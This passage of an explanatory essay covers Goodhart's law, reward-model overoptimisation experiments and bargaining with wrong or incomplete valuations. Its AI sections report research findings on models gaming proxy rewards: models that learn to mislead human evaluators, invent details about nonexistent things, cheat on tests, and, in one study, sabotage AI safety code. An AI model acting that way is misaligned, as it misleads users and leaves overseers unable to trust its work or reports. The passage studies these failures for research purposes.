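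Nguyen's main evidence comes from a study of US law school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking them, law schools had different missions, and applicants had to think about which kind of school they wanted. Afterwards, schools that pursued a mission the ranking formula ignored, such as serving disadvantaged communities, fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants. Most gave up those missions. Nguyen accepts that the schools may have been responding to incentives without changing their values. But based on Espeland and Sauder's study of applicants' online discussions, he thinks most applicants came to care about the rankings for their own sake. This is harder to establish, because employers also care about rankings, and people who discuss law schools online may care about rankings more than most applicants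 do.

Nguyen doesn't claim that value capture is always bad. A ready-made value is easy to use and to explain to others, and some people buy a step counter because they want it to motivate them. He objects that institutions design their measures to be easy to collect and compare, so the measures are unlikely to suit a particular person's life.

It is unclear whether a captured person is making a mistake. If true value means how good something is by her own standards, and steps are now her standard, she seems to be right that a day of walking went well. Nguyen's answer draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people find out whether a value suits them by living with it. Boredom and dread count against the value, and interest and enjoyment count in its favour. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He was much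 happier when he started looking for elegant climbs instead.

On this view, a captured person still has evidence against the measure, such as sore knees or a dull week, but has stopped using that evidence. She could start using it again, so value capture need not put her permanently beyond the Goodhart boundary. The people in Bakker's story are worse off, because they can also switch off the boredom and dread.

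### Whether an agent always has an expected value

A Bayesian might object that every outcome can be judged. A Bayesian agent can calculate an expected value for any outcome it can describe by averaging over its hypotheses about what is valuable, as the robot could when it was unsure whether its goal lay to the left or the right. The agent in *All I know is Goodhart* knew almost nothing about true value but still had an expected value for every plan.

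The figure may be of little use, however, if the truth isn't among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose a plan yields a reward of 1 each time a fair coin lands heads, but the agent considers only two possibilities, that heads come up three quarters of the time or one quarter. Each head triples the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, and each tail divides them by three. With four more heads than tails, the odds are 81 to 1 and the agent expects about 0.74 per toss, while with four more tails than heads it expects about 0.26. Because the coin is fair, the lead keeps changing forever, so the agent keeps swinging between two confident but wrong expectations. It expects the correct 0.5 only when heads and tails are level.

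The assumption that an agent gives the truth some probability from the start is called *realizability*. Demski and Garrabrant write that without it, the agent's beliefs can swing forever, its stated probabilities may not match how often things happen, and its estimates of averages or hidden quantities can be badly wrong. Even without realizability, if the agent initially gave a hypothesis a probability of one in a thousand, its predictions will never be more than about 10 bits worse in total than those of that hypothesis. But this guarantee only covers predictions of what the agent observes, and the agent may have to infer true value.

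Even if the right hypothesis is on the list, the agent needs evidence that distinguishes it from the others. The department whose work moved into a specialism too remote for any referee to judge has no such evidence. Suppose it thinks the work is equally likely to be important (worth 10) or trivial (worth 0). Referees would accept the papers in either case, so acceptances aren't evidence of which is true. The department's expected value is 5 before the first paper and still 5 after the thousandth, because it reflects only the department's initial assumptions and not an assessment of the work.

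This reply shows that an agent can have an expected value without being able to judge the outcome. The expected value may still be useful, since the department has to do something and may have no better guide. Demski and Garrabrant accept that Bayesian reasoning can in principle deal with extremal failure if the agent's probabilities reflect the risks well enough. An agent could also reserve some probability for all its hypotheses being wrong. But to include this in the average, it would need to know what outcomes are worth in that case, and it doesn't.

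The objection is weakest when standards don't determine an answer. One person could decide that a being that divides into a million people should have a thousand votes, and then calculate expected values as usual. Another with the same democratic principles could choose one vote or a million, and no evidence would show that either person was wrong. If they had to bargain over an election law, the result could depend on which numbers they happened to choose.

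## What experiments on AI systems have found

To observe overoptimisation, an experimenter has to know the true value of each outcome as well as its proxy score. Most experiments on language models use the scores of a larger or stronger model as a substitute for true value. A few use tasks with known answers, or simulated worlds in which the experimenters can define true value.

### A large model in place of human judgement

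Later work builds on an experiment that Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 generation and reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They had it compare pairs of answers and used 90,000 of the comparisons to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

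They applied optimisation pressure in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers get higher proxy scores. *Best-of-n sampling* leaves the model alone, draws n answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If no two answers tie, its KL divergence from the original model depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If a share q of the model's answers score lower than a given answer, picking the best of n draws makes that answer n × q^(n−1) times as likely as before, because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among the winning answers, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log q. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

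The KL divergence is about 0.6 nats for the best of 4 answers, 3.2 for the best of 64 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before true value began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per question to reach 10 nats.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose and then fell under both methods. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the average gain in gold score, the curves that fitted best were

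best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

A higher α means larger gains at first, and a higher β means the gains turn into losses sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2 (illustrative figures, not fitted ones). Under best-of-n, the gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. With 60,000 answers, the score is still 1.16. It would return to its starting level only when d is 5, which would take about 200 billion answers. In this example, best-of-n can therefore go past the peak but could hardly push the gold score below its starting level. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model.

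Reinforcement learning also took more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gains and losses. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods, although it works well within one method.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies withstood optimisation better, with β falling smoothly under both methods as the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, since proxies trained on fewer did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to it.

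The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it was better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes. They also found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

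They could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The expected gain in true value can then be no more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Even if p were 1, 600 comparisons would limit the gain to about 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 would limit it to about 5.2. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit by only 37%. If K is 4.5, the gain can't exceed 3 standard deviations however much data there is. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow roughly with log(pM), because a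 larger K risks overoptimisation and a smaller one wastes data.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold score rose in line with the square root of log M. The fit was close, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the comparisons contained no errors and about 0.95 to 0.96 when noise had changed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, a formula using log M fitted about equally well, so the data clearly show steeply diminishing returns, but the exact curve is less certain. The experiments used no human ratings, and they selected or reweighted answers the language model had already produced rather than training it.

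Normally distributed errors that are independent of true value would not produce a peak, so Gao and colleagues conclude that there must be another cause. They think it is mainly extremal failure, because optimisation produces answers unlike those on which the proxy learned to predict ratings. For instance, a proxy trained on answers where longer ones were better may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

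### How often true value falls

Experimenters don't need a stand-in for true value if the world is simple enough. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used small simulated environments, such as a grid in which an agent moves one square at a time. For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as true value, and mixed the two in varying proportions to make proxies. In 19.3% of about 30,400 cases, true value peaked and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. In the rest, it was highest at the end. The percentage depends on which environments and proxies they sampled, so it isn't an estimate for real tasks.

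They explain this geometrically, describing each way of acting by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. All possible ways of acting form a shape with flat sides and corners, and any reward function increases in one fixed direction across it. At first the optimiser can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises true value if the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away. At the edge of the shape, it has to turn and follow the edge, which may lower true value.

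Suppose an agent can act at most ten times, taking one action x times and another y times. The proxy is U = 2x + y, and true value is V = x + 2y. Starting from zero, the optimiser moves in the proxy's direction, adding two units of x for each unit of y, until it reaches the ten-action limit at x = 6.67 and y = 3.33. True value is then 13.3. The optimiser can now raise U only by replacing y with x, so it ends at x = 10 and y = 0, where true value has fallen to 10. If the proxy had been x + 1.1y, the optimiser would have replaced x with y after reaching the limit, ending at the highest possible true value, 20. A small change in the proxy can therefore determine whether true value falls.

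Karwowski and colleagues use this to work out when the optimiser should stop. Their method requires an estimate of θ, the largest plausible angle between the directions of the proxy and the true value. The optimiser stops once its gain in proxy score per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction. In the example, the angle is about 37 degrees, so sin θ is 0.6. Moving straight in the proxy's direction gains 2.24 per unit of distance, so the threshold is 1.34. Moving along the edge gains only 0.71, so the optimiser stops when it reaches the edge and keeps a true value of 13.3.

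The rule is deliberately pessimistic. If true value in the example were identical to U, the optimiser would miss the last 3.3 of a possible 20 units. In the experiments, the rule prevented the fall in every case but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. It offers no guarantee if the real angle is larger than θ.

### Newer experiments

The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons between answers. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted their results well, with GPT-4's preferences used as a stand-in for true value. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as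 remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and co-authors in which true value could also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise, depending on the conditions. For example, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n does no harm however large n is.

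Many developers now use a language model as the judge and give it a rubric, a list of criteria for each question such as "well-organized". In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions, with an inexpensive judge as the proxy. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

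Yang and colleagues argue that the stronger judge's bias can't explain this, because a constant bias would move its whole curve up or down without changing the curve's shape. They acknowledge that this argument fails if the judge's errors change as the model's answers change. They also have some further evidence that the model was exploiting the rubric. The model's answers became more alike late in training, and ignoring a random half of the criteria at each step reduced the fall on science questions to 16.4 points.

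In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models from the Qwen and Llama families against reward models from the same families (the proxy), and used the average score of two larger reward models as the gold standard. Between 41% and 66% of the rise in proxy score had no matching rise in gold score. A gap of that size need not mean harm, since true value rises more slowly than the proxy score even when errors are normal and independent. The gold score levelled off, where other studies had found a decline, and fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Almost all the later gains in proxy score therefore reflected no real improvement.

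Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. Their evidence is weak, because a single run with a looser penalty lost 0.067 standard deviations, which is within the range of the ordinary runs.

### When experimenters can check the answers

A gold model's score can be wrong too. Gao and colleagues print some of the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer selected from 10 was "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. The answer selected from 30,000 was a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which got 0.55. Optimisation had raised the gold score, although most people would surely prefer the sponge. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment can't detect errors caused by differences between the gold model's labels and what people want.

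Wang and colleagues tested their models on 300 ordinary factual questions and on questions about 300 things that don't exist, such as invented laws and novels. Another language model labelled the answers. The table shows the results before and after training against each proxy.

| Model and proxy | Correct on factual questions | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
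|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, trained against Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, trained against Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, trained against Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, trained against Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen proxy rewarded confident detail, so the models trained against it made up more information. The Llama proxy rewarded answers that seemed diligent, and the models trained against it mostly stopped answering and instead explained how to look things up. Correct answers became rarer in all four cases, even though the gold score on ordinary prompts had levelled off without falling much. The gold models could detect some wrong answers, since they gave lower scores to those that repeated a user's mistaken suggestion. But the average gold score barely reflected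 the problem, because the prompts used to calculate it rarely contained false premises or unanswerable questions.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) tested legal reasoning, using correct answers as the measure of true value. Training raised the proxy score but lowered accuracy on 320 new questions by 43 percentage points. Of these questions, 141 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The model's answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy was already falling early in training, from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45. This is strong evidence of harm in one training run, but it doesn't show how common such a large fall in accuracy is.

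Optimisation can cause similar problems without changing the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a result by Wahi (2026) in which a change to a model's instructions raised measured agreement between its explanations and the reference explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model was copying the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

### Human evaluators who approve wrong answers

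In all these cases, someone could still find the errors by checking. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes errors harder for people to find. They used tasks with known answers so they could compare people's judgements with the truth.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a general one based on preferences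 between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs in a similar way.

Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three set-ups, but barely increased how often the answers were correct. The table shows how the evaluators' mistakes changed.

| Task and reward | Evaluator wrong, before | Evaluator wrong, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
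|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first set-up, people ended up being wrong more than half the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. They were also more often completely confident in a wrong answer.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the change. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of individual evaluators got worse, depending on the set-up. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correctness itself, its answers became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people much less often. The problem therefore seems to have come from the flawed reward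 rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed that paper's code and found what they consider major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit, and could explain much of the result. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

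In the comments on the critique's forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, one reader reports that Wen defends the set-up as realistic, but the reader is not persuaded. Another reader used an AI model to look for bugs. Its output indicated that the code cut off some inputs, though the reader had not verified this. If so, a model that received only part of the passage would have had few ways to earn more reward other than sounding convincing.

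The table still shows how people judged those particular answers. But it is weak evidence about how competent training on human feedback affects evaluators, and the models had only 7 billion parameters. It also provides little evidence about evaluators with more time or better tools.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator can make mistakes like these without being careless or easily persuaded. Lang and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who see only some of what an AI system does and have to infer the rest. Their argument is mathematical, and starts from the fact that

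estimated value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

Suppose training finds the behaviour that an evaluator rates highest, but another behaviour has the highest true value. The evaluator must then overestimate the chosen behaviour more than it does the best one, or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, in which the system gives up true value to make its good work more visible.

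Suppose a careful repair is worth 10, but the evaluator can't see all the care taken and estimates its value at 7. A repair with a long report is worth only 8, because writing the report took time, but the evaluator sees everything and estimates 8. A hasty repair with faults that the evaluator can't see is worth 4, but the evaluator estimates 9. Training on these estimates favours the hasty repair. If the developers rule it out, training favours the repair with the long report, which is still worse than the careful one.

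This shows what must happen if training maximises the estimate without producing the best behaviour, but not how often that happens. Lang and colleagues also find that allowing for what the evaluator can't see sometimes recovers true value, but in other cases several different accounts of what is valuable fit the same feedback equally well.

### Reward hacking in recent systems

Automatic tests are a common proxy for working software. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else changes when a model learns to pass such tests without doing the task. They gave a model documents about this kind of cheating, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to it.

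Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other situations. When the researchers gave it work on code for AI safety research, it attempted sabotage 12% of the time. Safety training with ordinary chat questions made it behave well in chats, but much of the misbehaviour remained in tasks it did more independently. In other runs, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated on almost every task, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

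These results suggest that the harm from a flawed proxy can spread beyond the task it was meant to measure. They do not show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and told the AI systems how to cheat.

Cheating also makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, meaning how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

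The range is wide partly because success rates tend to fall gradually as tasks get longer. Suppose a model's success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time task length doubles. If counting cheating as success adds 20 points at every length, the estimated horizon becomes four times as long. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do, but counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to complete some of those tasks honestly.

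## Bargaining with wrong or incomplete valuations

In a negotiation, each side relies on its own judgement of what a deal is worth. A side that misjudges a deal may sign an agreement that makes it worse off or reject one that would have helped it. Standard bargaining theory leaves this out because it assumes that every party can value every outcome.

### Nash's solution

In a bargaining problem, two or more parties could all gain by cooperating, but there are several ways to do it and they prefer different ones. If they fail to agree, each gets its disagreement point. The *surplus* is what they gain together from an agreement, compared with their disagreement points. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, argued that two rational parties would choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains,

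(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B),

where u is a party's utility from the agreement and d is its utility from no deal.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter a few belongings. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gives up things worth 8 to him and receives things worth 20, so he gains 12. Jack gives up things worth 4 to him and receives things worth 9, so he gains 5, and the product is 60. If Jack also gave up his hat, which is worth 2 to each of them, Bill would gain 14 and Jack would gain 3, and the product would be 42.

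Nash derived this rule from four conditions. No other agreement should be better for both parties. Changing the zero or the unit of either party's utility should not change the agreement. If the situation is the same for both parties, they should gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change their choice.

To see how these conditions lead to the product, we can choose units so that the agreement with the largest product gives each party a gain of 1. No other available agreement can then give total gains above 2, because a lottery between it and the first agreement could have a product above the maximum of 1. If every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less were available, the situation would be the same for both parties, so they would choose a gain of 1 each. Removing the hypothetical options leaves that choice unchanged.

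Nash assumed that each party "can accurately compare his desires for various things" and knows the other's preferences. His first condition for a utility function is that a person can say which of any two prospects is better, or that they are equally good, and one of those prospects is making no deal. If the book and the whip turned out to be worthless to Jack, the exchange would leave him 1 unit of utility worse off than keeping his own things.

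### Misjudging what happens without a deal

Suppose that A and B can split 100 units of money if they agree on how, and that they care only about money. Failing to agree is actually worth 60 to A and 20 to B, so the surplus from a deal is 20. These values are their disagreement points, and Nash's solution gives each party its disagreement point plus half the surplus. The table shows what happens if A misjudges its disagreement point and both parties bargain as if A were right.

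| What A thinks no deal is worth | A's share | B's share | A's true gain | B's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (correct) | 70 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | −10 | 30 |
| 76 | 78 | 22 | 18 | 2 |
| 90 | no deal | no deal | 0 | 0 |

If A thinks walking away is worth 20, it accepts 50 when it could have had 60 by walking away. If A thinks walking away is worth 90, the parties would need at least 110 between them to agree, so they don't agree and lose the whole surplus. A mild overestimate helps A, because A then holds out for more and still gets a deal.

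For any estimate a below 80, A's share is (a + 80)/2, so small errors cancel out on average. If A's estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, A gets 75 or 65, for an average of 70. Larger errors don't cancel, because an estimate that is 30 too high leads to no deal, which is worth 60 to A, while one that is 30 too low leads to a share of 55. If the two are equally likely, A averages 57.5 and would do better to refuse to bargain. B averages 32.5, slightly more than the 30 it would get from a well-informed A.

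Negotiators call the disagreement point a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". *BATNAs in Negotiation* (Sebenius, 2017) describes several ways of misjudging it, including considering only what a party could do without the other side. Suppose a company is the only supplier of an essential part and its customer is the only buyer. If the supplier assumes that no deal means finding another use for its factory, it may value no deal at 20. But each company needs the other, so a refusal would more likely lead to further talks and a better offer, and refusing might therefore be worth 60.

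Sebenius advises a party to accept nothing worth less than the expected value of everything that would follow a "no". This is better than looking only at outside options, but it requires more judgement, because the party has to predict how the other side and any third parties will react, and revise its estimate when something changes, for example after a court ruling during the talks. Sometimes a party can also change the disagreement point deliberately.

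### Bargaining by proxy

Both parties can lose if they judge a deal by a proxy. Suppose a joint project would give each party extra income worth 5 but take away clean air worth 8, in the same units of true value, leaving each worse off by 3. If both judge the project by income alone, each expects to gain 5, and Nash's solution selects it. Neth gives GDP as an example of a proxy for welfare, and two governments could make this mistake if they judged a joint project by GDP.

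When both parties judge a deal by proxies, their consent shows only that both proxies went up, so it can't be treated, as it usually is, as evidence that the deal is good for them.

One party with sound judgement may not be enough to stop the project, even though either can refuse, because the other can pay for its consent. Suppose B takes the air into account and A doesn't. B needs a payment of at least 3 to accept the project, and A is willing to pay up to 5. The product of the gains as the parties see them, (5 − t) × (t − 3), is largest when the payment t is 4. B ends up 1 better off. A thinks it has gained 1 but has really lost 7, so the project goes ahead at a total loss of 6. B's judgement protects A only if the two have no way of making payments, because B then refuses the project.

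Bargaining also puts optimisation pressure on the proxy. Suppose the parties can build the project at any fraction f of its full size, and the loss of clean air is proportional to the square of f. Each party's true gain is 5f − 8f², which peaks at about 0.78 when the project is just under a third of its full size. But every increase in size raises both incomes, so parties who count only income will agree on the full project and lose 3 each.

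### When a party's preferences give no answer

So far, each party has had a definite valuation, even if it was wrong. A party may instead be unable to say which of two outcomes it prefers. Economists can represent such a party with a set of utility functions instead of one. The party weakly prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If two of the functions rank the two options in opposite orders, the party "reserves a judgment", as *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) puts it.

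*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) compares incomplete preferences to those of a group that decides only by unanimity. A single person can be in the same position, for example when choosing a car by price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. In an example from *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* (2005), a firm cares about both profits and sales and may be unable to rank two results if one has higher profits and the other has higher sales. This differs from indifference, because a tiny increase in one result's profits would make an indifferent firm prefer that result, but a firm that can't compare the two would usually still be unable to rank them.

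Such a party needs a rule for acting when it has no preference. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, proposes *inertia*, the rule that a decision-maker keeps the status quo unless it prefers a new option. He first circulated the theory in 1986 and named it after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainty without them. Bewley's decision-maker has a set of possible probabilities and prefers one gamble to another only if it has a higher expected value under all of them. Inertia also works for a party with a set of admissible valuations.

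Suppose A can say only that having no deal is worth between 50 and 70 to it. Nash's solution no longer gives a single answer, because A's share could be anything from 65 to 75. Under the inertia rule, A rejects any share of 70 or less. If B can say only that having no deal is worth between 10 and 30 to it, B rejects any share of 30 or less. No split of 100 satisfies both, although the midpoints of their ranges are the same 60 and 20 as before.

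The starting point also matters more than it would for a party with a definite valuation. If A is not yet in a deal, it will turn down a share of 65, because accepting isn't better on every valuation. If A is already in a deal that gives it 65, it will stay, because leaving isn't better on every valuation either.

### Why trade fails

Suppose everyone in a group thinks the chance of a flood is somewhere between 30% and 50%. Under Bewley's rule, each of them would buy a ticket that pays $100 after a flood only for less than $30, and would sell one only for more than $50, so they won't trade with each other. Two people will bet on the flood only if the lowest probability one of them considers possible is higher than the other's highest. Bewley thinks this explains why people often disagree about joint decisions but rarely bet on who is right.

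The same reluctance can prevent people from insuring each other. Suppose Ana harvests 120 tonnes in a wet year and 80 in a dry one, while Ben harvests 80 in a wet year and 120 in a dry one. Each values a harvest at the logarithm of its size, so both dislike risk. If whoever harvests more gives the other 20 tonnes, both have 100 tonnes every year. If both put the chance of a wet year between 45% and 55%, this arrangement is better for both at every probability in that range.

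If their range is 35% to 65%, no exchange is better for both at every probability in that range. At 65%, Ana would give up her harvest only for a guaranteed one of at least 104 tonnes, and Ben would want the same for his at 35%.

As Bewley points out, this outcome is still Pareto optimal, because there is no alternative that both farmers prefer. But that depends on what they can judge. If wet years actually come half the time, the swap would have benefited both farmers, and they have lost something without knowing it. There may be no such loss if they can't compare the options because their standards don't determine which is better.

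Trade fails in Bewley's theory because the farmers can't rank the options, and so they stay where they are. Caution alone does not explain the failure. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed another theory, in which people judge each option by its worst expected value, so every option has a definite rank. With the wider range of 35% to 65%, Ana would judge her own harvest by the case where only 35% of years are wet and Ben would judge his by the case where 65% are, so both would gladly swap.

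A common objection to incomplete preferences is that they make people easy to exploit. Someone who chooses arbitrarily between options they can't rank might swap one thing for another, swap that for a third, and then pay to get the first one back. Inertia prevents this because the person only swaps when the new option is clearly better. Bewley accepts that inertia is consistent with rationality but doesn't follow from it. He also gives an example in which someone who ignores the possibility of being offered insurance later does worse than someone who plans for it, at every probability in the range.

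Evidence for the theory is limited. Bewley cites an experiment by Einhorn and Hogarth that tends to confirm a gap between the prices at which people will buy and sell insurance against events whose probabilities are vague. He notes that other theories also explain such a gap, and describes his own applications of the theory to the economy as speculation.

One of these applications is to wage bargaining. Suppose a company's workers and owners agree on how to divide the benefits of working together fairly, and have the same information, but can't tell what the company's prospects are. They may honestly disagree about what a fair division requires, and no outsider can say who is right, so each side can also exaggerate its opinion with little fear of exposure. Bewley suggests that strikes and lockouts discourage exaggeration by making it costly to hold out, and that the threatened costs must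 be larger when prospects are vaguer. Simple contracts, long contracts and formulas such as last year's wage plus inflation could all be ways to avoid repeating the argument. If he is right, being unable to judge outcomes makes bargaining more expensive even when the parties eventually agree.

### Solutions for uncertain utilities

Economists have extended Nash's solution to bargaining with incomplete information. Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, model the bargaining as a game, identify its especially stable equilibria and choose the result that maximises a generalised product of gains. Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, uses different axioms to look for agreements that are fair and efficient and give the parties no reason to lie. These theories deal with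 private information, where each party knows its own situation but not the other's. They don't cover the case where a party can't value its own outcomes.

Uncertainty about the other party can by itself greatly reduce the gains from cooperation. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) considers agents in distant parts of the universe who cannot communicate. Each might still compromise with the others' values, because its own choice is evidence about what similar agents will choose. In one example, there are two sets of values, and each benefits by the square root of the resources an agent spends on it. Working the example through, compromising gives a gain of about 41% over not compromising if every agent thinks half of the others hold the opposite values, about 5% if it thinks a quarter do, and about 0.6% if it thinks a tenth do. Treutlein adds that it is unclear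 what the disagreement point should be here, since there are no talks that could fail.

In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025), a mediator looks for an agreement using only the direction each party would like to move from the current proposal. The parties provide much less information than a full numerical valuation would require, but they still have to know which changes would be improvements.

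Bastianello and LiCalzi (2018), in *The probability to reach an agreement as a foundation for axiomatic bargaining*, choose the proposal most likely to be accepted by both sides. For example, if A and B are dividing 100, a mediator might think the least A would accept is equally likely to be anything from 60 to 100, and the least B would accept is, independently, equally likely to be anything from 20 to 60. If A's share is x, the chance that both accept is (x − 60)/40 × (80 − x)/40. This is highest when x is 70, the same share that Nash's solution gives A, although the chance that both accept is still only one in 16. The method can find the proposal people are most likely to accept, but it doesn't determine whether they are right to accept it.

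The parties can also postpone part of the decision until they know more. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) surveys ways for a group to share gains of uncertain size. In one approach, which Charnes and Granot began and Granot later developed, the members promise each other amounts and then adjust them to the actual result. If two partners promise themselves 60 and 40 but the venture earns only 50, they can keep the ratio and take 30 and 20. This works for money because the partners can count it afterwards, so it would not help them share an outcome that nobody could value even in hindsight.

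The survey also covers the *core*, the set of agreements that no subgroup could abandon to make all its members better off. In some models, one uncertain payoff counts as better than another only if, for every amount, it is at least as likely to exceed that amount. Many pairs of payoffs can't be ranked this way, so fewer subgroups have an alternative that is clearly better for all their members. The core is therefore at least as large as it would be if members ranked all payoffs by, say, their medians. This means that incomplete preferences can help keep an existing agreement in place, although they can also make an agreement harder to reach.

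### Omitted features as missing parties

Neth's Minimal Balance condition requires that the best outcome leave some omitted feature above its minimum. He argues for it informally by comparing features to parties dividing a fixed budget.

Nash's solution seems to support him. If any party gains nothing, the product of the gains is zero, so whenever everyone can gain, everyone does. Rasmusen (2020) notes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that Nash's axioms extend to any number of parties. In the example where true value is happiness plus beauty and both are zero without a deal, the product is largest with about 3.32 of each, which is also the outcome with the most true value.

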